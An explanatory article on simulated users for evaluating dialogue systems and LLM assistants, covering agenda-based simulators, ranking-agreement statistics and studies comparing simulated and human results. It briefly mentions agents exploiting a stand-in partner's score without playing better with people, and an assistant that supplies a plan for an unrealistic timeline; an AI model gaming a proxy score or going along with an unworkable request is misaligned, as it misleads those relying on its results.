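# Simulated users for evaluating dialogue systems and AI assistants

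## What simulated users are and why evaluators use them

A simulated user, also called a user simulator, is a program that plays the human side of a conversation so that developers can test a dialogue system without recruiting people. The idea is decades old, and early versions followed hand-written rules or statistics from recorded dialogues. Most current ones are large language models (LLMs), the kind of text-generating model behind ChatGPT, told to act like a customer or a student.

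Evaluators use simulated users to test several kinds of system. A task-oriented dialogue system helps a user complete a defined task, such as booking a table. An LLM assistant helps with almost any request, from solving a maths problem to writing an awkward letter. An agent is a language model that can use tools as well as talk, for example to look up an order in a shop's database and change it. The system under test is the one being evaluated.

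Developers test a great deal of software, including language models, with a fixed list of inputs. This works poorly for conversation, because messages written in advance can't adapt to what the system says. Suppose a developer tests a restaurant's booking system with four prewritten user messages: a request for a table for four on Friday, "Seven o'clock, please", "Half past eight is fine" and "One of us uses a wheelchair". These messages suit a system that asks for a time, reports that seven is full, offers half past eight and then asks about access. A second system asks about access first, which is arguably the better order, but it gets the answer "Seven o'clock, please" and loses marks. A third system never asks about access and isn't penalized, because the fourth message mentions the wheelchair anyway. Neither result is a good guide to how the system would perform with a real diner.

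*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on longer conversations with LLMs, distinguishes static evaluations, where the conversation history is prepared in advance, from interactive ones, where the next user message depends on the model's last reply. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a static benchmark for spoken assistants, gives every model the same finished conversation and scores only the reply to its last message. It uses this design because pre-recorded follow-ups can stop making sense once an early reply departs from the script. The design is also fair and easy to repeat, but it doesn't test how a model continues from its own earlier replies.

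Some failures develop only over several turns. In one scenario from *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user first asks for help with a beginner's inventory spreadsheet, then adds barcode scanning, a payment system, several shop locations and demand forecasting, and finally asks for a plan to build it all within a couple of months. The assistant should reply that the timeline no longer makes sense. The model in the example noted how complex the project had become but still supplied a month-by-month plan.

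### One conversation through the four parts

An evaluation with a simulated user has four parts: a task, a simulated user, a system under test and a scorer. The restaurant booking example can illustrate all four.

The task specifies the user's goal and what counts as success. Here the user needs a table for four on Friday, prefers seven o'clock but will accept half past eight, and has a wheelchair user in the party. The task also sets what is in the restaurant's database, which shows no tables at seven and two at half past eight, one of them upstairs.

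The simulated user receives the diner's side of the task but not the database. It may also receive a user profile, which describes the user's knowledge, preferences and way of writing. Here, the profile might describe a diner who writes short messages and volunteers little. The simulated user might open with just "Hi, can I get a table for four on Friday?" The system under test, which has the database but not the task, asks for a time. Given the conversation so far, the simulated user answers "seven". The system looks up Friday evening and offers half past eight, and the simulated user accepts because the task allows it. The conversation continues until the simulated user signals that it has finished or the turn limit is reached.

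When the conversation ends, the scorer might check the database for a single booking, for four people, at half past eight on Friday, at the downstairs table. A system that never asked about access and booked the upstairs table fails, even if the conversation was pleasant. A score based on checking facts like these is called a verifiable reward. The scorer might instead be a judge model, a language model that reads the finished conversation and grades it. The system's success rate is the share of conversations, over many tasks, in which it completed the user's task.

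In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) write the same loop as a pair of probability distributions. At turn $t$ the simulated user draws its message from $\pi_u(\cdot \mid I_u, S_u, H_{t-1})$, where $I_u$ is what the user knows, $S_u$ is the user's writing style and $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far. The assistant draws its reply from $\pi_a(\cdot \mid I_a, H_{t-1}, y_u^t)$, where $I_a$ is the assistant's own information and $y_u^t$ is the message it just received. After the last turn, a rater $\pi_r$ grades either the whole conversation or something it produced, such as a finished document. The difference between $I_u$ and $I_a$ is important because an assistant that already had everything the user knows could complete the task at once, without a conversation. Disclosure refers to when the user reveals task information and how much of it they reveal. A simulated user that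 discloses too readily leaves almost no conversation to evaluate.

*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) gives a broader definition that also covers search engines and recommender systems. Its simulated user chooses each action based on the task, the user's characteristics, the interaction history and the system itself. The system matters because people behave differently with different systems, so a simulated user that imitates people talking to last year's assistant may be a poor guide to how they would talk to this year's.

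To compare systems, the evaluator keeps the scenarios, simulated user and scorer the same and changes only the system under test. Chen and colleagues did this with nine models on 490 scenarios, and the models passed between 43% and 60% of them. The procedure that produces the simulated user's messages stays the same, but the messages themselves can differ between systems. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) gives its simulated user the same objectives for every model and lets the wording adapt to each model's replies.

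### Writing the turns and rating the system

The simulated user in the restaurant example only wrote the diner's messages, but evaluators often want it to give the diner's opinion as well. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates producing the user's turns from rating the system. People and language models each played customers and answered the same survey questions about the customer-service agent, such as how efficient it was and whether they would use it again. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also counts judge models as a form of user simulation, because they give a verdict in the user's place.

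There is little reason to expect a model that writes realistic user turns to also give realistic ratings, or the reverse, though using one model for both is convenient. Realistic turns leave things out and show impatience roughly where people would, while realistic ratings depend on objecting to the same things people do. Among the sixteen models in Zhou and colleagues' main results, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, gave the ratings closest to people's but had the communication style furthest from theirs. An evaluator who checked only the ratings would have thought it the best simulated user of the sixteen.

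Some designs keep user simulation and grading apart. In TurnFlow, a separate language model picks out the relevant evidence from the assistant's final reply, and fixed rules turn that evidence into a pass or a fail.

### What evaluators gain and what they risk

Evaluators use simulated users largely because the established methods, which Balog and Zhai review, have drawbacks. Fixed test collections are repeatable but leave out most of what users do. Studies with recruited participants capture real interaction, but nobody can repeat one exactly, because participants learn from doing a task and a system that appears a year later needs a new group. Companies can also observe the users of a live product. This reaches far more people, but the company has little control over who they are or what they attempt, and a poor experimental version may put customers off. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022),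 in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, still regard human evaluation as the most reliable kind, but they point out that the same person may score differently depending on mood, and that it is too expensive for the many small comparisons developers make while building a system.

Simulation is cheaper and faster than testing with people. The people in Dou and colleagues' study spent more than twenty minutes on each conversation, and simulation cost less than 3% as much as the human evaluation. Simulation has also become much easier to set up. As Ni and colleagues note, older simulators for recommender systems needed large amounts of user data and served only one form of recommendation, whereas a general-purpose language model needs little more than a written description of the user. Evaluators can also reuse the same simulated user to test a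 later system, or change one trait, such as patience, and keep the rest the same. Language models usually sample their words, so two runs will differ, but running each task several times and averaging the results reduces much of that variation.

The risk is that a system may work well with the simulator but not with people. According to Zhou and colleagues, an agent that does well with a simulated user has shown that it can handle that simulator's choices about when to share information and how to react to mistakes. Those choices tend to be lenient. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that language models trained to be good assistants produce cooperative, well-organised user messages, which can make the assistants they test look better than they are. With most general-purpose models playing the customer, Zhou and colleagues' agent succeeded more often than it did with people, an effect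 they call "easy mode".

An over-helpful simulated user can change the ranking of systems, which is worse than raising every score by the same amount. Suppose one restaurant booking system asks about access needs and another does not. If the simulated user mentions its wheelchair in the first message, both systems can succeed. With diners who mention it only when asked, only the first would. The simulation therefore hides this difference and favours the careless system. Development can make the problem worse, because a team that keeps whichever version scores best will, over time, select versions that suit the simulated user's habits. Ranking agreement, which is how closely the order of systems in simulation matches the order found with people, is therefore arguably the most important property of a simulated evaluation.

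### The same problem in cooperative games

Researchers on cooperative games ran into this problem before LLM assistants were in wide use. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by delivering soups. They recorded people playing together and trained models to copy the players' moves, a technique called behaviour cloning. One cloned player served as a training partner for an agent, and another, built from separate recordings, stood in for the human in the tests. Agents that had trained only with other agents did badly with the stand-in, while the agent that had trained with a cloned player did far better. When 60 people played with the agents, the one trained with a cloned player still came out ahead, but by less. It won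 in three of the five kitchens and roughly tied with its best rival in the other two. Carroll and colleagues guess that people worked out the other agents' habits and adjusted, which the stand-in could not do. Later researchers have continued to test agents with people. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) does not use stand-in scores to assess agents that trained against a human model, because such agents can exploit the score without playing as well with real people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested their Overcooked agent with a cloned player and with 73 people, and it came first in both tests. Clones can also lose human conventions. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) cloned players of Hanabi, a card game in which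 partners communicate through hints. The clone kept the most common convention but lost a rarer one that the human players used heavily, in which a hint about one card means the partner should play another.

Conversation is harder to simulate than any of this. A cook in Carroll and colleagues' kitchen has six possible actions, while a diner's next message can be any sentence, so a simulated diner can be wrong in its tone, its length or what it reveals. Goals are also harder to simulate. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen and share one reward, but even they can have hidden preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that ruins its partner's plan for tomato soup by adding onions. Hidden preferences are normal in conversation, and finding out what the user wants is often most of the work.

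A delivered soup earns the same points whether the partner is a person or a clone, but Mehri and colleagues find no definition of good dialogue that holds across uses. A restaurant system has to be factual and relevant but can be dull, while a system for casual chat also has to be interesting. An evaluator therefore has to decide which qualities to rank dialogue systems on before asking whether simulated users and people rank them in the same order.

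## Deciding what a simulation has to get right

Even after an evaluator has chosen to rank booking systems by success rate, how good the simulated diner has to be depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. A crude simulated user may be enough to show that a system has a fault. Showing that system A beats system B takes a better one, and getting a whole ranking right takes a better one still. The most ambitious claim is that simulation predicts the success rate itself, so that a system which completes 80% of bookings in simulation would complete about 80% with people.

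### From finding a fault to predicting a success rate

A single simulated conversation can show that a system has a fault. Suppose a simulated diner mentions a wheelchair and the booking system then reserves the upstairs table. The database records the wrong booking, so it hardly matters that a real diner would have phrased the request less neatly. The evaluator does need to check that a real diner could have written something similar, and that the simulated diner didn't cause the failure, for example by giving the wrong day. But the conversation can't show how often diners would run into the fault. A series of conversations without failures doesn't show that a system has no faults either, because a cooperative simulated user may never do the thing that triggers one.

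To show which of two systems is better, a simulated user has to react differently when the systems do different things. A list of faults isn't enough, since both systems will have some. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user that asked two agents for a YouTube channel package that included a logo and a banner. One agent produced the image files, while the other only wrote prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect", so a score based on its reactions would not have reflected the difference.

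Comparing two systems correctly is also little evidence that a simulated user can rank a larger set. Five systems make ten pairs and ten make 45, and a simulated user that can tell a good system from a very poor one may be unable to separate two good ones. Even a correct ranking is an average over users. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four language models, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulation recovered the broad order of the four models but reproduced individual judgements far less well than a baseline based on how consistent people were with themselves. A developer might use such a simulation to pick one model for everybody, but not to work out which users would prefer which model. The broad order is little help with one of the study's main questions, whether a model tuned to each person beats one tuned on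 everybody's pooled preferences, because people separated those two by only a small margin.

A team deciding whether a system is good enough to launch needs the success rate itself, because the best of five systems may still fail half its users. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) uses calibration error, the gap between simulated and human success rates averaged over groups of tasks of similar difficulty. Simulated users can also match the overall human rate but fail on different tasks. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) therefore compares how many conversations fail, which ones, and how. With one of its language models, the simulated user without a persona came closest to the human success rate of 61%, but no method was best on every measure.

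### Order and error in symbols

Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, give the claims about order and success rate a precise form. They write $M(CA, U)$ for the performance of a conversational agent $CA$ with a population of users $U$:

$$M(CA, U) = \frac{1}{|D_U|} \sum_{d \in D_U} m(d, G)$$

Here $D_U$ is the set of conversations between the agent and those users, and $m(d, G)$ measures whether conversation $d$ achieved the user's goal $G$. If $m$ is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, $M$ is the success rate. Replacing the people with simulated users $U^*$ gives the estimate $M(CA, U^*)$.

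An earlier definition, by Zhang and Balog, required only that the estimate preserve order: whenever $M(CA_1, U) < M(CA_2, U)$, it should also be true that $M(CA_1, U^*) < M(CA_2, U^*)$. Bernard and Balog object with an example. Two agents succeed with 10% and 20% of real users. One simulator puts them at 5% and 80%, and another at 15% and 25%. Both simulators get the order right, but a developer who trusted the first would launch an agent that fails four users in five, believing that it fails one in five. Bernard and Balog therefore want the absolute error to stay within a threshold:

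$$|M(CA, U) - M(CA, U^*)| \le \varepsilon$$

The evaluator chooses $\varepsilon$ to suit the purpose, and of two simulators, the one with the smaller error is better for evaluation.

A small error doesn't guarantee the right order, however. If each estimate can be off by as much as $\varepsilon$, two agents are certain to come out in the right order only when their true rates differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. The better simulator in the example is off by 5 points each time and the agents are 10 points apart, so errors of the same size in opposite directions would have produced a tie at 15%. The order depends on the difference between the two errors. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the amounts by which the simulator overstates each agent, then

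$$M(CA_2, U^*) - M(CA_1, U^*) = M(CA_2, U) - M(CA_1, U) + (e_2 - e_1)$$

If a simulator's errors are the same for every system, they don't change the ranking, however large they are. Smaller errors can change it if they affect some systems more than others, as when the simulated diner's early mention of the wheelchair helped only the careless booking system. A simulator good enough for a stronger claim is therefore not always good enough for a weaker one. It can get every success rate right to within a few points and still be useless for choosing between two agents that are one point apart. Fixed test collections have the opposite limitation, which evaluators have long accepted. Balog and Zhai consider them suitable for comparing systems but not very useful for measuring how much any system helps its users.

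### Why training is a different job

Developers also train systems by having them hold many conversations with a simulated user, while an algorithm reinforces whatever earns a high score. Bernard and Balog argue that a simulated user for training should choose its next move as a real user would in the same situation, whereas one for evaluation only has to lead to the same system performance as real users would.

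A simulated user could be good for testing a system but bad for training it, or the reverse. A simulated diner who is vaguer but more patient than real diners might complete the same share of bookings, because the two errors offset each other. Testing with it would give the right success rate, but a system trained with it would learn to ask long strings of questions that real diners wouldn't sit through. A simulated user that is rude or confused far more often than people are could be good practice for a system, but the success rate with it would be too low.

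Bernard and Balog looked for such disagreements with simulated users that differed in patience and in how positively they viewed the outcome. They ranked these users by how closely their behaviour matched a reference population, and again by their error in success rate. In six of ten comparisons, the rankings disagreed on more pairs than they agreed on. In one case, the simulated user whose behaviour was closer to the reference missed the success rate by 80 points, while a less similar one missed it by 20. The evidence is weak because each ranking covered only four simulated users and most of the success labels came from a formula with hand-picked weights.

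*SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) gives a clearer case from web search. A common test of realism is to train a classifier to tell simulated sessions from real ones, scored from 0.5 if it can only guess to 1 if it separates them perfectly. On one set of search logs, two simulated searchers were about equally easy to spot, at 0.91 and 0.92. Zerhoudi then used each of them to rank ten artificial search engines of known quality. One ordered 41 of the 45 pairs correctly, and the other only 24, barely more than chance. The less accurate searcher clicked on results according to their position on the page and ignored what they contained, so its clicks carried almost no information about which engine was better. Over 48 combinations of simulator and data, the classifier's score had almost no relation to how well a simulator ranked engines. Some other measures of realism predicted this better, especially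 how far down the page the simulated searcher clicked. Realism therefore still matters for ranking, but the part that matters is whether the simulated user reacts to quality.

Some of the best evidence on training comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), which trained copies of one small assistant on different simulated users. Training on a language model told to play a person raised the assistant's score in conversations with that same simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared assistants on writing tasks, they chose this one over the untrained original only 50.6% of the time, which is no detectable gain. When the simulated user was instead a model fine-tuned on messages people had sent to chatbots, participants preferred the trained assistant to the original 58.1% of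 the time.

The fine-tuned simulated user was therefore better for training, but it wasn't reliable for testing. In conversations with the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained on the role-playing model scored 12 points higher than the original assistant, an improvement that people didn't notice. The judge models that gave the scores, or the different mix of tasks, may partly explain this. Either way, a system's score with the simulated user it trained on is poor evidence of how it would do with people. *MIMESIS* (2026) warns that a simulated user can match people's style of communication and still make the task easier or harder than people do, which changes the successes and failures that the system learns from.

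### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

Evaluators usually sum up ranking agreement in a single number. Kendall's tau is a count of pairs. Let $P$ be the number of pairs of systems that simulation and people put in the same order, and $Q$ the number they put in opposite orders. With $n$ systems and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Spearman's rho uses ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between system $i$'s rank with people and its rank in simulation, then, again without ties,

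$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

*A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) gives an equivalent definition of rho as the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. Both measures run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Tau is easier to interpret because, without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1 + \tau)/2$.

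Take five invented booking systems:

| System | Success with people (%) | Success in simulation (%) | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| B | 62 | 80 | 18 |
| C | 55 | 68 | 13 |
| D | 54 | 71 | 17 |
| E | 30 | 40 | 10 |

Nine of the ten pairs agree. The exception is C and D, which people put one point apart and the simulation puts three points apart in the opposite order. Tau is therefore $(9 - 1)/10 = 0.8$. C and D are each one rank out of place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and rho is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Most readers would consider either value good, but neither reflects the simulation's average overstatement of success, which is 14.6 points, because both measures depend only on rank.

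The two measures also don't account for how far apart the misranked systems score. C and D, which the simulation swapped, differ by one point. If it had swapped A and B instead, tau and rho would still be 0.8 and 0.9, but a developer who followed it would have launched a system 8 points worse than the best one available.

Real results often contain ties, especially after rounding. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, use a version of tau that allows for them:

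$$\tau_b = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + T_1)(P + Q + T_2)}}$$

$T_1$ is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking, and $T_2$ is the number tied only in the second. If the simulation had given C and D the same score, $\tau_b$ would be $9/\sqrt{10 \times 9}$, or about 0.95.

### Weak systems raise the correlation

If the evaluator removes system E, which nobody would have launched, six pairs remain and five of them agree, so tau falls to $(5 - 1)/6 = 0.67$ and rho to 0.8. If the evaluator instead keeps E and adds three even worse systems, all of which the simulation places correctly, there are 28 pairs with one mistake, and tau rises to 0.93. The simulated user is the same in all three cases, and it is no better or worse at telling C from D.

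Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, found this effect in real data. They compared two rankings of 75 search systems, one based on human judgements of the search results and one on a language model's. Tau was 0.89 over all systems but only 0.51 among the top 20, where the two rankings disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. The top system in the language model's ranking was fifth in the human one. Deutsch and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared automatic scores for summaries with human ratings. For one popular score, tau was 0.77 over all pairs of systems and 0.42 over the fifth of pairs with the closest scores. For another, it was close to zero when the systems differed by no more than a typical published improvement.

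These studies cover search and summarization, but the same arithmetic applies to dialogue systems. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) ranked 25 agents in simulated conversations. A judge model's ranking correlated with the ranking by verifiable reward at a rho of 0.94, but the judge model chose the wrong agent in 31% of near-equal pairs. Developers mostly need help with near-equal pairs, such as this month's version of a system and last month's. A high correlation across a wide range of systems is good evidence that a simulation can catch a badly broken version, but much weaker evidence about which of two good versions to launch.

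Some of the disagreement on close pairs comes from the human study. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that human ratings are noisy, so a second study could produce a different correlation. Suppose that the true success rates of C and D are 55% and 54%, and that each system talks to 200 people. The difference between the two measured rates then has a standard error of about 5 points, and the human study would put D ahead roughly two times in five. Reliably detecting a one-point difference would take nearly 40,000 conversations per system. An evaluator with a few hundred should probably call C and D tied and not count the swap as an error in the simulation.

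### How much a few systems can show

Five systems are few, and a correlation over five systems is a rough estimate. The standard way to attach a confidence interval is the Fisher transformation, which Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) set out in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*. It stretches the correlation $r$ onto a scale where its error is roughly normal, adds and subtracts a margin, and converts the results back. For a 95% interval the limits are

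$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm 1.96 \, \frac{c}{\sqrt{n - b}}\right)$$

with $b = 4$ and $c = \sqrt{0.437}$ for tau, and $b = 3$ and $c = \sqrt{1 + r^2/2}$ for rho. For the five booking systems, the interval for tau runs from −0.19 to 0.98 and the interval for rho from −0.17 to 0.996. The data are compatible with almost perfect agreement and with none. With four systems the formula for tau breaks down altogether, because it divides by zero. The same tau of 0.8 over 25 systems would have an interval of 0.67 to 0.88.

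Counting the possible rankings directly gives a similar result. There are 120 ways to rank five systems, and five of those rankings have a tau of at least 0.8 with the human ranking, so a simulator that ranked at random would reach 0.8 about 4% of the time. With four systems, it would reach 0.67 or better one time in six.

The Fisher formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, which they often don't. The usual alternative is bootstrapping, which repeatedly samples the data with replacement and recomputes the correlation to see how much it varies. The evaluator has to choose what to redraw. Redrawing only the inputs, such as tasks, shows whether the same systems would keep their order on other inputs. Redrawing the systems as well shows whether the agreement would extend to other systems of the same kind, which is what a developer with a new version needs to know. Deutsch and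 colleagues (2021) computed 95% intervals from half of their data and checked how often these contained the correlation in the other half. Intervals from redrawing both did so 82% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 58% to 70% for intervals from redrawing only the inputs. Bootstrapping can't make up for a lack of systems, though. With only five systems, a redrawn sample contains, on average, between three and four different ones.

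Finding out whether the agreement holds beyond the handful of systems already tested requires testing more systems. Running more simulated conversations with the same systems only makes each one's simulated score more precise.

The same caution applies when evaluators compare simulated users with each other. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used six simulated users to rank nine agents and compared the results with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The simulated user from SimulatorArena had the highest tau, 0.67, while the one with the best overall score, which also counts similarity to real users' behaviour, had a tau of 0.44. Nine agents make 36 pairs, so if there were no ties, the first simulated user put 30 pairs in the right order and the second 26. By the Fisher formula, the intervals for tau are 0.22 to 0.88 and −0.10 to 0.78. A paired test would be more exact than comparing two intervals,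 since both simulated users ranked the same agents, but a difference of four pairs out of 36 is weak evidence for choosing between them.

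## Simulated users built from rules and recorded dialogues

In 1997 Wieland Eckert, Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini proposed testing spoken dialogue systems with a simulated user that consisted of nothing but probabilities. It didn't produce speech or even sentences. It worked with dialogue acts, which are compact descriptions of what an utterance does, such as request(time) for "What time would you like?" and inform(time=19:00) for "Seven o'clock, please". Given the system's last act $a_s$, the simulated user drew its own act $a_u$ from

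$$P(a_u \mid a_s)$$

A bigram model chooses the simulated user's next act based only on the system's last act, and is named for these pairs of neighbouring acts. When the system asks for a time with request(time), for example, the simulated user might name a time with 80% probability, ask the system to repeat itself with 15%, and hang up with 5%.

The bigram model contains nothing specific to restaurants or flights, so it is easy to apply to a new task, but it has no memory. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2005), point out that a reply may fit the question before it but make no sense in the conversation as a whole. A simulated diner could ask for a table for four, then six, then four again. Levin and colleagues later restricted the replies to plausible ones and added probabilities for how much extra information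 the user volunteers, which let them set how cooperative the user was. Their user still had no fixed goal and could change its requests endlessly, but it was good enough to expose errors in a system's strategy.

Later designs gave the simulated user a goal. Olivier Pietquin, for example, made each probability depend on the goal, so that a user who wanted a particular airline would tend to act accordingly. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young trained versions of the bigram, Levin and Pietquin models on recorded calls to travel-booking systems and found that simple statistics could still distinguish simulated dialogues from real ones. They also warned against relying on any single statistic. A simulated user that always hangs up after the average number of turns gets a perfect score for dialogue length, even if what it says is nonsense.

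### The agenda-based simulator

The design that became standard for task-oriented systems came two years later. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007), divide the user's state $S$ into an agenda $A$ and a goal $G$, and the goal into constraints $C$ and requests $R$:

$$S = (A, G), \qquad G = (C, R)$$

Constraints are what the user needs, and requests are what the user wants to find out. In the restaurant example, the constraints are four people, Friday, seven o'clock and step-free access. The only request is for a booking reference, which stays blank until the system supplies it.

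The agenda is a stack of dialogue acts the simulated user has yet to perform, with the most urgent on top. Before the conversation starts, the program turns every constraint into an inform act and every request into a request act, and puts bye() at the bottom. On the user's turn, the program pops (removes) the top $n$ acts, which become the user's message. It draws $n$ at random, usually a small number, and larger values make the user more talkative.

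After the system replies, the program updates the goal and then the agenda. It fills in any request that the reply answered, and it may change a constraint, for instance if the database has nothing suitable. It then adds, or "pushes", one act for each item in the reply. A question about a constraint pushes the answer, while a value that contradicts the goal pushes a correction such as negate(). Finally, a clean-up step deletes duplicates, empty acts and requests that the system has already answered. If the system's turn $a_m$ has $M$ items and $N'$ acts remain on the agenda, the probability of the acts that go on top is

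$$P(A''[N'+1..N'+M] \mid a_m, G'') = \prod_{i=1}^{M} P(A''[N'+i] \mid a_m[i], G'')$$

where $A''$ and $G''$ are the updated agenda and goal. Each factor covers one item and one new act, so a developer can set the probabilities by hand and needs no recorded dialogues.

The agenda for the restaurant booking might develop like this over three turns:

| Turn | Agenda before the diner speaks, top first | Acts popped |
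|---|---|---|
| 1 | inform(people=4), inform(day=Friday), inform(time=19:00), inform(access=step-free), request(reference), bye() | 2 |
| 2 | inform(time=19:00), inform(access=step-free), request(reference), bye() | 1 |
| 3 | affirm(), inform(access=step-free), request(reference), bye() | 1 |

In the first turn, the diner asks for a table for four on Friday, and the booking system asks what time. The question pushes inform(time=19:00) onto the agenda, and the clean-up deletes the older copy already there. In the second turn, the diner says "seven o'clock", and the system replies that seven is full and offers half past eight. The goal update changes the time to 20:30, which the task allows. The news that seven is full pushes an empty act, which the clean-up deletes, and the offer pushes affirm(). In the third turn, the diner accepts.

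If $n$ had been 2 in the third turn, the diner would also have mentioned the wheelchair, so disclosure depends partly on a random number. The diner also tends to disclose everything, because every constraint starts on the agenda and will be mentioned unless the conversation ends first. An evaluator can change this, with an exactness that few other designs allow. For example, a developer who wants a diner that mentions the wheelchair only when asked could keep the constraint in the goal but leave it off the starting agenda, so that only a question from the system would push it onto the agenda.

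Schatzmann and colleagues set the probabilities in their simulated user by hand and used it to train a tourist-information system. When 40 people tried the trained system, it recommended a suitable venue in 145 of 160 dialogues (90.6%), although its speech recogniser had a word error rate of nearly 30%. This is good evidence that a simulated user with hand-set probabilities can train a usable system, but because people tried only one system, the result doesn't show whether such a user can rank systems correctly.

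### Learning the user from recorded dialogues

Writing the rules takes expertise, and even a simple restaurant task has many awkward cases. One remedy is to keep the agenda but estimate its probabilities from data, as Keizer, Gasic and colleagues did in *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation*. Another is to train a neural network on recorded dialogues to choose the user's next move. This requires no handwritten rules, but the network learns only what the recorded users did, and its moves may stop matching the simulated user's goal.

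In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches using the restaurant dialogues in MultiWOZ, a widely used collection of conversations about tourist information and bookings. Three of their simulated users followed an agenda. The other three used a neural network whose inputs were the user's last message, the system's reply, a record of the conversation so far and the goal. To produce sentences, some simulated users filled in templates, some retrieved real users' sentences from the collection, and some generated new ones.

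Shi and colleagues then trained six booking systems, one on each simulated user. They tested each system with the simulated user it had trained on, cross-tested it with all six, and had 100 crowdworkers try it and say whether it had solved their problem. A partial solution counted as half a point.

| Simulated user in training | Success with that user (%) | Average success with all six (%) | Solved, according to people (out of 100) |
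|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, retrieved sentences | 92.5 | 93.5 | 90.6 |
| Agenda, generated sentences | 98.0 | 88.2 | 90.4 |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 96.5 | 57.3 | 82.3 |
| Agenda, templates | 98.3 | 82.0 | 81.4 |
| Learned, templates | 97.8 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Learned, end to end | 79.8 | 46.1 | 60.7 |

At the time, researchers often reported a system's success with their own simulated user. Ranking the six systems by that measure gives an order almost unrelated to the ranking from people's ratings. The two rankings agree on only eight of the 15 pairs of systems (Kendall's tau of 0.07), and the system that people rated highest came fifth. Ranking by the cross-test average agrees with people's ratings on 13 pairs (tau of 0.73).

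Shi and colleagues conclude that evaluators who can't afford a human study should test with several different simulated users. This is sensible, but their data suggest that much of the gain comes from giving all the systems the same test. When each simulated user is used alone to rank the six systems, tau (allowing for ties) ranges from 0.14 to 0.73, and the agenda-based user with generated sentences does exactly as well as the average of all six users. However, an evaluator couldn't have known in advance which user to pick, and averaging avoids the worst choices. These values are all rough because there are only six systems, and people's scores for the top two are too close to separate, as are those for the next three.

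The cross-test was much less accurate about the success rates themselves. The agenda-based users completed their task in only 20% to 36% of conversations with the three systems trained on learned users, whereas people gave those systems 61 to 82 points out of 100. Testing with a simulated user can evidently greatly underestimate a system's performance if the system wasn't trained with similar users.

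How well the simulated dialogues read was a poor guide to which simulated user would be useful. Ten volunteers gave their highest overall rating, 4.74 out of 5, to the learned user with templates, but the system trained with it came fifth of six when tested with people. They gave their second-lowest rating, 3.36, to the agenda-based user with generated sentences, which ranked the systems as well as the average did. Shi and colleagues attribute the problem with learned users to limited coverage. Their agenda-based users have an explicit rule for asking whether anything else is available, while the learned users kept to the most common paths through the recorded dialogues. A system trained with learned users therefore had little practice with a question that real diners ask.

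### How the rankings fared with people

A public competition also used agenda-based users as its official test. *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (Kim, Galley and colleagues, 2019) describes a track in which twelve teams built systems for tourists who might need several bookings in one conversation. The organisers tested the systems with an agenda-based user from ConvLab, an open-source platform for dialogue research. They then dropped the weak systems and had crowdworkers talk to the rest.

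The system with the best success rate in simulation, 88.80%, used a neural model to understand the user and elaborate hand-written rules to decide what to do. The best success rate with people, 68.32%, went to a different team, which had fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to do the whole job. A developer who picked the winner in simulation would therefore have picked the wrong system. The 20-point gap doesn't measure how much simulation overstated success, because the two figures come from different systems. Kim and colleagues give only the best result of each kind and a baseline, which isn't enough to compute tau for the field or to show how well the rest of the ranking held up.

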